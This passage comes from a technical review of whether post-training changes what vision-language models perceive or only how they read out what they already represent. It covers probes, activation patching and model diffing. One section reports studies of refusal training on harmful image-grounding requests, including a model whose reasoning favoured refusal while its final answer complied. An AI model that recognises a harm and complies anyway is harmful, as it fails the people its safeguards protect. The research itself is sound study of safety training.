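The 20,000 pairs came from a public dataset of questions about everyday scenes, science, documents and geometry. They reward correct answers and don't teach the model to refuse harmful requests or to be polite. Because the two answers in a pair often differ about something visible in the picture, a model can lower its loss by representing the picture more accurately.

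Refusal training would send the encoder a different signal. In a typical preference pair, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one fulfills the request. The loss can fall without any change to the image tokens if the harm is clear from the user's text, but if it is visible only in the image, the gradient could push the encoder to separate harmful images from harmless ones, with unknown effects on how it represents other details.

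The content of the answers seems to matter. When Song and colleagues kept only items whose chosen answer was under 30 words, DPO's lead on the benchmarks fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points with the 1.5B backbone. They think the chosen and rejected answers differ less when they are shorter. Refusals are usually short and mention little of what the picture shows, so they may teach the encoder even less, though nobody measured the encoder in the short-answer experiment.

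Many developers also prevent the effect by freezing the encoder, as in *ASTERISM*. Song and colleagues list seven public code bases for training multimodal models by reinforcement learning. Four update the encoder and three freeze it, including LLaVA-RLHF, the only one of the seven aimed at conversation.

### Larger changes from joint training

Song and colleagues compare their SFT condition to a step in the development of Perception Encoder, a family of vision encoders first trained to match pictures with captions. The largest encoder has 50 layers. For most tasks, its middle layers produced the best features, and its last layers were much less useful.

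The vision encoder's developers dropped its last three layers and joined the rest to a Llama 3.2 backbone with 3 billion parameters. They then trained all the weights to predict text about 70 million images, documents and videos. They call this step "language alignment", but it was meant to connect vision and language and included no training on preferences or refusals.

After preference training, the encoder's final layer was the best one for every type of task tested. Its output became more useful for locating objects from a description, although the training data had no examples of that task. The information was probably already in the middle layers, and training carried it to the output. For reading documents and charts, the new output worked better than any layer of the original encoder, so training must have improved the features themselves.

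To check that the change was in the encoder, the developers froze both versions of it and paired each with a new language model. Average accuracy on documents and charts rose from 60.8% to 72.4% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.8% to 72.9% with a Qwen2.5 backbone, so the benefit didn't depend on the family of language model used in training.

These gains are several times larger than the differences of about one to two points that Song and colleagues found between SFT-trained and DPO-trained encoders, as one might expect with 70 million examples instead of 20,000. If a model's encoder stays trainable throughout, most of the change in the encoder's features probably happens during joint training, before preference training starts.

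### Reinforcement learning with an encoder baseline

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four tasks in which the model acts on what it sees, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. At 11 checkpoints, beginning at the start of training, they fitted probes to read a relevant fact, such as the number of holes, from the encoder's output and from two layers of the backbone.

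On the lake task, accuracy for the encoder stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% with no upward trend, while accuracy for layer 17 of the backbone rose from 80.6% to 91.7%. A second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, showed the same pattern. Accuracy went from 72.2% to 71.1% for its encoder and from 78.9% to 85.0% for its layer 17, while the accuracy of its answers about holes rose from 42.2% to 51.9%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved the use of visual information already in the model. An experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before this training supports their conclusion. When they made its later layers attend more to image tokens, without changing any weights, its accuracy on the hole question rose from 28.9% to 33.9%. Accuracy fell to 23.3% when they increased attention to text tokens instead.

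This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the lake test had only 180 pictures. The encoder's accuracy varied by six pictures over the run, so a two-point improvement like the one Song and colleagues found, about four pictures here, could have been missed. The paper also doesn't specify whether the encoder's weights were trainable, and it notes that features can change while probe accuracy stays flat. The better-supported conclusion is that most of the improvement came from the backbone. If part of that improvement was at the backbone's image positions, the model's perception changed too, even though its encoder did not measurably improve.

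### Safety training and the encoder

Safety training can change a vision encoder if developers apply it there directly. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP to represent unsafe pictures and captions more like safe ones. This moved the weights of the vision and text encoders less far from the originals than an earlier method, Safe-CLIP, did. It also kept more of CLIP's general ability to recognise things without task-specific training, averaging 60.2% compared with 52.2%. Making an encoder safer can therefore reduce its ordinary recognition ability, by an amount that depends on the method. However, this training acts on CLIP's own features rather than on a language model's answers.

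Studies of refusal training in full multimodal models have not examined the vision encoder itself. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning raised the refusal rate by 76 to 90 percentage points on harmful requests to locate something in an image. The hidden states for those requests also moved from the region typical of harmless requests toward the region typical of harmful ones. The researchers measured those states at the last token of the prompt, where the backbone has already combined the image with the request, so the shift can't show whether the encoder's features changed.

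A model's refusal behavior can change without any change in its encoder. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) notes that safety in audio models can weaken even when the encoder is frozen.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would repeat Song and colleagues' experiment with refusal pairs and a trainable encoder, and would also measure the encoder's features before post-training.

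### Visual detail lost behind a frozen encoder

Training on text can also affect how a model processes an image after the encoder. In *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA models with a frozen encoder. They hypothesised that a loss on words alone preserves only the details that help predict those words. For example, a model can predict a caption about a group of people holding a large flag without keeping the flag's colour or the number of people.

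The hidden states at the image positions became much less similar to the encoder's features after the early layers and stayed that way, apart from a slight recovery in the middle layers. Similarity here means how far the two place the same items close together. The comparison is between layers of a trained model, not between the model before and after training, and the states can differ from the encoder's features without losing information.

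Their training experiment is stronger evidence. The method, called VIRAL, adds a second term to the usual loss on words:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(g(h_i^{(16)}),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(16)}$ is the hidden state of image token $i$ in layer 16 of 32, $g$ is a small trainable network, $y_i$ is the target feature for that part of the picture, and $\lambda$ weights the new term. The loss falls as the backbone's states become easier to map onto the target features.

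The targets can come from the model's own CLIP encoder or from another encoder, such as DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The table gives results for a 7B model.

| Training | CV-Bench 2D (counting and position) | MMVP (pictures CLIP confuses) | What's Up (spatial relations) | POPE (object presence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on words only | 56.8% | 28.2% | 40.1% | 85.7% |
| With CLIP targets | 59.5% | 29.3% | 44.5% | 88.1% |
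| With DINOv2 targets | 59.7% | 33.3% | 48.6% | 88.3% |

The CLIP row is the better test of lost detail because its targets contain only information the encoder already supplied. Keeping the backbone close to those targets improved all four scores, so ordinary training had discarded useful visual information or left it unused. But the same model's score on MME, a general benchmark, fell from 1,650 to 1,548. The further gains with DINOv2 may reflect visual knowledge that CLIP lacks.

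Yoon and colleagues also shuffled the order of the image tokens before they entered the backbone and asked 788 questions about spatial relations. The ordinary model's correct answers fell only from 400 to 374, which suggests that it made little use of where things were in the picture. The correct answers of the model trained with DINOv2 targets fell from 414 to 360. Both models used the same frozen encoder, so the greater reliance on position came from training the parts after it.

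## Changing only the language model

Researchers can isolate the language model's effect by training two language models differently on text, attaching each to the same frozen vision encoder, and giving both the same training on images.

### Two backbones, one vision recipe

Instruction tuning normally teaches a model to answer from the question alone. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) compared this with a variant that puts a relevant passage before each answer and computes the loss only on the answer. The variant should teach a model to rely more on the material it is given than on its memory. The researchers trained three base models each way on the same 29,000 text-only examples.

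Each version then went through LLaVA's two stages of vision training, with the CLIP encoder frozen throughout. In the table, "invented objects" is the share of objects in the model's descriptions that are not in the picture, and "coverage" is the share of the picture's objects that the descriptions mention. The POPE score combines precision and recall. The last column is a GPT-4 rating of open-ended answers.

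| Backbone | Text training | Invented objects | Coverage | POPE | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Standard | 9.3% | 47.8% | 84.7 | 53.4 |
| | With passages | 7.3% | 48.0% | 85.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 9.1% | 53.8% | 87.3 | 55.7 |
| | With passages | 8.6% | 54.6% | 87.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 8.5% | 49.1% | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| | With passages | 7.2% | 52.9% | 88.8 | 78.5 |

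Coverage rose slightly in all three pairs, so mentioning fewer objects doesn't explain why the models invented fewer. The gains on POPE are less than one point. The large gains in the last column depend on a rubric that the researchers changed to penalise invented details heavily. Under the original rubric, the average gain was 8.8 points instead of 18.1.

The advantage grew towards the end of long descriptions, where a model has more of its own text to continue from. In a test on text questions, the standard models attended mostly to the words they had already generated, while the passage-trained models attended more to the passage. A similar tendency could explain why the passage-trained models described pictures better, although the test involved no pictures.

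The result shows that text training alone can make a model's later reports about images more accurate, but not where in the model the improvement arises. The two models in each pair received the same encoder features, but each had its own trained projector, so their image tokens may differ. Both backbones were also instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares two kinds of instruction tuning and has no untuned backbone as a baseline.

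### What ordinary instruction tuning does to context

Text experiments give some idea of what such a baseline might show. They put a statement in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, and measure how often the model follows it. A photograph of a blue banana similarly conflicts with what the model learned.

Instruction tuning usually makes language models less susceptible to statements in their context. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models were generally at least as susceptible to contradictory context as their tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, since its tuned version agreed with the context 18.1% more often. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), added context lowered the scores of three base models by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5% on one dataset. After instruction tuning, the drops were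 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that tuned models resisted a false fact much more than base models when the prompt stated it briefly, but that the difference nearly disappeared when a coherent passage presented it. A picture is neither a brief claim nor a passage, so it is hard to predict from these results whether an instruction-tuned backbone would rely on the picture of the blue banana more or less than a base one.

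### The same encoder, read in two ways

The vision encoder often supplies more information than a given model uses. CLIP does poorly on spatial relations and fine detail, but Li, Koh and Du (2025), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found that models that generate text scored significantly higher on many such tasks while using the same encoder with the same weights. Some of the fine detail that CLIP's features are commonly said to miss is therefore in them, but CLIP's method of comparing images with text fails to use it.

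That method compresses a picture into one vector and measures its similarity to a caption's vector. A generative model instead receives a separate token for each patch of the picture. In controlled experiments, Li and colleagues attributed the generative models' advantage to these patch tokens, information about their positions, and weighting that depends on the prompt. Neither better training data alone nor a stronger text encoder closed the gap. The generative models kept their lead even after further training turned them into CLIP-like encoders that compare vectors, so the advantage doesn't depend on producing answers in words.

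The comparison shows how much can change while the encoder stays fixed, but the two systems differ from each other far more than an aligned model differs from its unaligned version. Some of the gain may also arise at the backbone's image positions, and that part would count as better perception by the whole model.

### Tracking features through training

Model diffing compares a model's internal features before and after a stage of training. It often relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state $x$ from a few directions out of a large dictionary:

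$$x \approx \sum_f a_f(x)\,v_f$$

The direction $v_f$ is a feature, and $a_f(x)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "left of".

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, started with a dictionary of features trained on the text-only Llama 3.1 8B. They continued training it on hidden states from LLaVA-MORE, a multimodal model with the same backbone, while that model answered questions about 50,000 images. Because the new dictionary starts as a copy of the old one, features with the same index should correspond. The cosine between their directions measures how far the feature has rotated.

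They counted a feature as adapted if it responded during questions about images and its cosine was in the lowest quarter. About 5% of features qualified. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two more models in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* and found about 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B. These figures can't show that vision training changes little, because the cutoff caps the count at 25% however much the features rotated.

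To test whether the model uses a feature, the researchers removed its direction at the text positions in every layer and left the image tokens alone. Removing one of the top spatial features lowered accuracy on the corresponding questions about spatial relations by 6 to 31 points, while accuracy on general image questions changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing random features lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points.

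Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten features from PaliGemma 2 before and after its instruction tuning. Spatial accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points before tuning and 12.3 points after, so the tuned model appears to depend on these features much more. The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers chose the features for their effect in the tuned model. A model that answers spatial questions poorly also has less accuracy to lose.

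These findings all concern text positions, which the researchers chose because the old dictionary fitted them well, whereas the states at image positions were much further from anything in the text-only model. The method therefore tracks how a backbone learns to take in visual information when it reads a question, but it provides little evidence about whether the representation of the image itself changes. The training also mainly targeted visual skill, not preferences or refusal.

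Removing a single feature from PaliGemma 2 lowered its rate of compliance with requests whose harm is apparent only from the image by 18 to 28 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. Without the feature, the model may fail to detect the harmful content, or it may detect it and not comply. Either would lower the compliance rate, so the drop doesn't show which happened.

### The closest test, on text

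Laubrock addressed the question of representation and readout most directly, comparing six text-only base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The main task was the human-or-AI judgment described earlier, on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries.

Probes separated the two classes well in every model, with a median $d'$ of 2.66 for the newspaper texts and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of these answers by 0.34 on average across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), with drops in 14 of 18 comparisons. With three wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, though individual results varied a lot with the wording. Where developers had released intermediate checkpoints, most of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any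 preference training.

#### Locating the change

Two experiments on the textbook summaries traced the change in OLMo 2 and Apertus. The first was model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. If SFT had altered only the last steps before the answer, the upper layers would have determined the result. In Apertus, $d'$ was 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 after SFT. Joining the base model's first eight of 32 layers to the SFT model's upper layers gave 0.59, and the reverse combination gave −0.50. The early layers therefore mattered most, but both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so stitching itself also affects $d'$.

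The second experiment patched activations between checkpoints. At layer 16, replacing one Apertus checkpoint's hidden states for the text itself with the other's changed almost nothing. Swapping the states at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference. The SFT model rose from −0.04 to 0.41, and the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

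By layer 16, though, the later positions already contain information from the text, so Laubrock repeated the exchange from layer 2 upward. In OLMo 2, the text states made no difference at any depth. In Apertus, they accounted for roughly a quarter to two thirds of the change in the lower layers and none from layer 14 on. Post-training had thus mainly changed how the models draw on the text when they process the question, but in Apertus it had also changed the early processing of the text.

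Results from probes agree with this. A probe fitted on the base model and applied to the post-trained one lost at most 0.15 in average $d'$ at the text positions. At the last position of the prompt, in the upper third of the network, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9. In four of the six families, on at least one set of texts, even a newly fitted probe did worse there after post-training, so some of the information had become harder to read where the answer forms.

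#### A judgment that post-training repaired

The opposite happened with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes identified the true ones perfectly in every base model, but several of those models answered badly. SFT raised $d'$ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to the highest measurable value, 4.54, in Apertus.

From about the middle of the network upward, the improvement again came from the positions after the statement. In lower layers, the statement's own states contributed. Inserting only these states from the post-trained model into the base model transferred up to 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2, 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In OLMo 2 the figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the statement's states could not depend on the question. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated sentence,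 which is the closest result in the study to a change in perception, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation without retraining.

#### Two thousand examples

The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training helps with one judgment and harms the other. A search of OLMo 2's data found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and none to judge whether a text came from an AI. To test the effect of such examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of news texts. The table gives the $d'$ of the answers.

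| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of three kinds of text but pushed its judgments of chat messages below chance. Probe performance hardly changed. For chats, $d'$ was 1.42 before this training and between 1.32 and 1.45 after it. The base model already had features that separate AI-written news from human-written news. After training, the model's answers followed these features even on chats, where they point to the wrong answer. Its answers on individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the output of a news probe fitted on the base model.

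A small amount of training can therefore determine how a model reads information it already represents. But the run with ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen after OLMo 2's official post-training, so we can't conclude that missing examples caused that decline.

### Would the same happen with images?

There is good reason to expect something similar. When a prompt puts the picture first, the model has to attend to the image positions to answer a question about it, just as it attends to the text positions to answer the question about authorship. Retraining the backbone can change how it attends in both cases. A fine-tuning set may also contain many examples of one visual judgment and none of another.

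But authorship was unusually easy to represent. A probe on the average of the input word embeddings, before any layer of the model, already reached a $d'$ of 1.48 on the chats, so post-training could do little to damage that information. A comparable visual property would be one the encoder already makes explicit, perhaps whether a picture shows a dog. Counting objects or working out which one is behind another may need processing in the backbone, as negation does, in which case training could change the representation itself.

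Image positions are also trained differently from text positions. In pretraining, every text position learns to help predict the next word. In a LLaVA-style model, the loss covers only the words of the answer, so training shapes the states at image positions only through their effect on predicting those words. This might make them easier to alter, but joint training on trillions of tokens might equally make them stable. The text study also traced the change in only two models for authorship and four for negation. Applying the same exchange of states to image positions before and after post-training would be a much better guide than the analogy with text.

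### Refusal training behind frozen visual parts

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* comes closer to that test because its researchers fine-tuned only the language backbone and froze the encoder and projector. They presented each harmful request in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a box or point on the image. For example, one request asked which area of a room someone could use to take drugs unnoticed.

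Counting a refusal as a "yes" to the question "Is this request harmful?" gives a sensitivity ($d'$) and a criterion ($c$) for Qwen3-VL-8B on one set of requests. The values below are calculated from the reported refusal rates, with the usual correction for counts of zero.

| Form and stage | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before | 78.0% | 0.0% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
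| Words, after | 92.9% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Box, before | 9.7% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Box, after | 96.5% | 3.7% | 3.6 | 0.0 |

When the model answered in words, training mainly made it readier to refuse and hardly affected how well its refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones. When it had to return boxes, training made its refusals separate the two much better, but only as well as the original model's refusals already did in words. The original model could evidently distinguish these requests but failed to act on the distinction when it had to return coordinates.

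VisionReasoner-7B gives a more direct example because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it was asked for a box in response to questions that invite stereotypes about people in a photograph, its reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but its final answer was a refusal in only 0.6%. On the other two sets of requests, its reasoning rarely included objections, so recognizing a problem but not refusing doesn't explain every failure.

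#### Movement toward the refusal region

The researchers also measured hidden states along a refusal direction, scaled so that the average harmless text prompt is at 0 and the average harmful one is at 1. Fine-tuning moved harmful requests for a box from 0.08 to 0.49 in VisionReasoner and from 0.23 to 0.56 in Qwen3-VL. Harmless controls moved much less, from 0.04 to 0.11 in VisionReasoner and from 0.15 to 0.25 in Qwen3-VL.

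This is a selective change in representation, but it is poor evidence of a change in perception. The measurements come from the last token of the prompt, which already combines information from the picture and the request. The direction can reflect recognition of harm, readiness to refuse or both. In the dataset used for the table, the pictures contain no dangerous objects for the model to learn to recognize, because the harm comes only from combining a harmless picture with a request.

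The models also kept their ordinary visual skill. On a benchmark that asks a model to point at things in pictures, Qwen3-VL scored 65.5% before training and 65.4% after, while VisionReasoner went from 62.4% to 64.1%. The researchers froze the visual parts so that training would affect output behaviour rather than visual representations. Freezing alone can't guarantee this, but the stable scores suggest that any change at the image positions did little harm to the models' ability to locate objects.

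#### Refusal learned in one form

If training had taught the model to notice harm better, learning to refuse in one form should also increase refusals in the other. The researchers tested this by removing all the safety examples that asked for boxes. Refusals in words still rose on two of the three sets of requests, but refusals to give boxes fell below the original model's already low rates, to 1.8%, 0.0% and 3.0%. Keeping only the safety examples that asked for boxes raised refusals in both forms, to between 71% and 96%.

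The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because the first mixture had 20 refusals and the second had 100. The first also kept 1,548 ordinary examples in which the model returns coordinates, which may have taught it to return them whatever the request. Even so, a model that had learned to refuse a harmful question in words still drew the box. A change in how the model answers explains this much more easily than a change in what it sees.

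## What hidden states contain when the answer is wrong

A model can represent something in a picture and still answer wrongly, even when the request is harmless and nobody is pressing it for a particular answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied errors on ordinary questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. Using a probe, they estimated that the hidden states contained the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. After they allowed for the probe's own mistakes, the lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%.

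If most ordinary errors are of this kind, finding such a gap in an aligned model is not evidence that alignment caused it.

### An ostrich with three legs

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced one kind of error through the layers. They used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes a familiar number. One pair shows an ostrich with two legs and then with three, and others alter chess pieces, flags and logos. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

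Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it also gave the familiar number for the edited version. Prompting it to count the legs made little difference.

To see whether the model represented the third leg, the researchers trained a probe on each layer's hidden state at the last position of the prompt. The training pictures were ordinary photographs of one to nine objects that the model had counted correctly, and none showed an edited ostrich. The researchers then applied the probes to edited pictures for which the model had given the familiar number. In 49.8% of these cases, a probe in the middle of the network gave the true number a probability above 50%. For the 7B version of the model, the figure was 62.5%. In later layers, the probes gave the familiar number a higher probability than the true one.

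The researchers counted only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out photographs. But the probe had to find the true number at only one such layer, which gives a noisy probe several chances to be right by accident. In the other half of the 3B model's cases, the probe didn't find the true number at any of these layers, so the model may not have represented the third leg at all.

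#### How much the third leg moves the answer

The next step was to compare the two pictures in each pair. For pair $p$ and layer $l$, let $s_{p,l}$ be the probe's score for the true number minus its score for the familiar one, and let $t_p$ be the same difference in the model's own output scores. The edit changes them by

$$u_{p,l} = s_{p,l}^{\text{edited}} - s_{p,l}^{\text{normal}}, \qquad M_p = t_p^{\text{edited}} - t_p^{\text{normal}}$$

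If the model bases its answer on the information the probe reads, pairs with a large $u$ should also have a large $M$. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a regression slope, the change in $M$ for a one-standard-deviation increase in $u$. The slope was 0.123 for layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 for layers 24 to 35.

The link in the late layers is strong partly because the model computes its answer from the last state. The link in the middle layers may be weak partly because of the probes, whose accuracy rises sharply only after layer 16. Two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, showed the same late rise, starting at 59% and 77% of their depth.

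Activation patching gives causal evidence for the 3B model. The researchers ran the model on the two-legged ostrich and, one layer at a time, replaced the state at the last prompt position with the state from the three-legged run. The replacement moved the output scores toward the true number by an average of 0.067 just before layer 27 and 0.223 just after it. Almost all of the increase came from that layer's attention step, which added 0.160, while its MLP step changed the effect by −0.003.

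At the final layer the shift was 0.301, which is the average effect of the whole edit because a replacement there reproduces the edited run's output exactly. The third leg raised the odds of the true number over the familiar one by a factor of only about 1.35. More than half of this effect came through the attention step of a single layer.

The researchers replaced the hidden state only at the last position. The image positions still showed two legs, and later attention steps could read them again and undo the replacement, so the patching result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the earlier states.

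#### Training the backbone on the edited pictures

Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on pairs like these to train add-on weights in the 3B model's language backbone. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%, so the image tokens must have contained enough information to tell the pictures apart. However, the training pictures came from the same benchmark, with 30 slightly altered copies of each, so the model may have learned to recognise particular pictures rather than to count legs.

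When the researchers moved only the retrained middle layers into the original model, accuracy reached 24.3%. The largest gains came from replacing the last 14 to 20 layers.

### When the expected answer is also the right one

A model that answers from expectation is right on most photographs, which hides the problem. To expose it, Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in 12 benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines were unrecognisable. Depending on the model, between 28.7% and 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every step.

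On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE object questions, about half of the answers never changed as the pictures were blurred, and 93.3% of those were correct. Accuracy on all the questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. Some unchanged answers are reasonable, because if a picture has no dog in it, "no dog" is still the right answer after blurring. Others are harder to justify, such as when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating. It kept answering hay, although the correct answer was grains, and its explanation drifted from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat.

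A harsher test replaces the picture with a grey rectangle. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that some models answered certain spatial questions below chance with the picture and better without it, so they were using the picture but answering the opposite of what it showed. Across capable models, answers about left and right used the picture correctly, answers about above and below came mostly from expectation, and answers about which object was nearer were often the reverse of what the picture showed.

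Probe accuracy on a relation did not predict whether the model's answers about it depended on the image. The relation that probes read most accurately was the one whose answers depended least on the image. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence about where an answer came from unless the researcher also tests the model without the image.

### The place of the loss depends on the task

In the ostrich experiment, the true number was often readable at the last position of the prompt. In other tasks, the information never reaches that position. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, marked a point or shape in one picture and asked which of four candidates in a second picture matched it. The encoder processes each picture separately, so the backbone has to make the comparison.

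The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, some calculated from reported differences. Chance is 25%. Before grading the answers, Zhang adjusted the model's scores for the four answer letters to remove any general preference among them, so such a preference can't explain the gaps.

| What has to match | Read from image positions | Read from answer position | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a squiggle | 100% | 64% | 43% |
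| The same point in two views of one scene | 86% | 80% | 78% |
| The same part of two different objects | 60% | 43% | 46% |

With squiggles, the result of the comparison reaches the answer position, but the output does not reflect it. With object parts, the image positions contain information that never reaches the answer position. The first column overstates the model's ability, because the researcher tells the readout where to look in each picture, while the model has to find the marked places itself. For exact copies, even the encoder's features give a nearly perfect score, because the shapes are identical.

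Zhang then tested whether the model uses what the probe reads at the answer position. Removing, doubling or quadrupling that part of the hidden state changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. So the probe had found a correct signal with no detectable effect on the answer.

Intervening on the comparison itself worked much better. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and Zhang identified a few that carry information from the first picture's tokens to the second's. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on object parts by 25 to 28 points. Because the heads act at the image positions, training them changed how the backbone represents the pictures. That is a change in perception by the standard set out earlier, even though the encoder stayed the same.

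#### Arrows in a diagram

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on drawings of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. The model named a node's colour correctly 95.5% of the time, but scored close to the 50% chance level on which way an arrow pointed (53.9%) and whether a path connected two nodes (55.9%).

Linear probes could barely recover an arrow's direction from any single encoder state. They did much better at the question words naming the two nodes, so the backbone seems to assemble this information once the question identifies the relevant nodes. Probes for path information scored only slightly above chance. The test was lenient, since the researchers counted any accuracy above chance as success and used only the best-scoring position in the image.

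They also checked whether the model uses the information the probes find, by overwriting the informative image positions with an average state. Doing this at the backbone's input lowered accuracy on node shapes by 52 points more than overwriting random positions did. The check is uninformative for arrow direction because accuracy was already too close to chance to fall much.

#### Depth that a ruler could find

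A probe result can also make a model look more perceptive than it is. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, rendered scenes of coloured blocks and asked about relations such as whether a cube would fit through a gap. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a linear probe predicted each object's depth from the image tokens entering the backbone with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) of 0.86, which rose to 0.93 by layer 16. In the 8B model, $R^2$ rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.89 at layer 28.

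When the same models had to draw a map of the scene from above, their maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true depth relative to width. A regression given exact pixel measurements and no access to the model reached an $R^2$ of 0.87, because an object's position in these pictures largely reveals its depth. The probe shows that the picture's information reaches the backbone, but it doesn't establish that the backbone has worked out a three-dimensional layout that the models then fail to report.

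A perfect layout would not have helped these two models much either. Given the ground coordinates as text, they answered only 53.0% and 55.8% of the true-or-false questions correctly.

Larger models fail at a different step. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly when given coordinates and exact definitions. When given pictures, at low reasoning effort, they were 21 to 35 points less accurate if the flat image was misleading than if it wasn't. They have trouble working out the layout from the picture, which looks more like a failure of perception. Their hidden states aren't public, so only the companies can run the probes.

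#### Every fact right, the combination wrong

Some errors on visual questions have little to do with vision. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour and compatible partners. With eight cards, the model had to choose the only three items that met every condition.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every field of every card correctly in 362 of 400 grids, but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those, compared with about 1.8% for random guessing. Gemma 3 27B, which read isolated cards perfectly, succeeded in 19.75% of grids, and in 33.5% when given the same facts as text instead of a picture. The picture makes the task harder for Gemma, but most of its failures remain without it.

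Dai and colleagues trained two kinds of probe at the last position of the prompt. One predicted whether a given item belonged to the solution, with an AUC between 0.685 and 0.729 across four models (0.5 is chance). The other predicted whether the model was about to answer correctly, with an AUC of only 0.521 to 0.611. They warn against taking the higher AUCs as evidence that the model has solved the problem internally. Each item had its own probe, and eight separate predictions need not form a valid set. A probe could also do fairly well by relying on a simple pattern, such as cheaper items being more likely to fit the budget.

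They then made one wrong card look attractive and kept the cases where this misled the model. Replacing all the prompt's hidden states at layer 24 with those from the unaltered grid corrected 88% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's four-card failures, but doing so at layer 27 corrected only 3%. The positions that produce the answer must therefore take in most of what they need between those layers. The main ostrich experiment used the same model, and the jump also came at layer 27. Finding this in two quite different tasks makes it more credible that the answer is determined late in this model.

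### Failing to see and failing to know

A wrong answer about a picture may also come from missing knowledge. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked where an insect in a photograph is native to. The model answered the East Coast of North America, but the insect was a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. When asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, the model correctly said yes.

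They sorted errors by putting each model through four tests in order:

- **Recognition.** The model has to accept the right name for the thing in the picture and reject three wrong ones.
- **Visual evidence.** For things the model does recognise, the researchers degrade the picture step by step and record when recognition fails.
- **Answer.** If the model recognises the thing, they check its answer to the original question.
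- **Access to the fact.** If that answer is wrong, they ask again with the name in the question. A correct answer now means that the model knew the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture.

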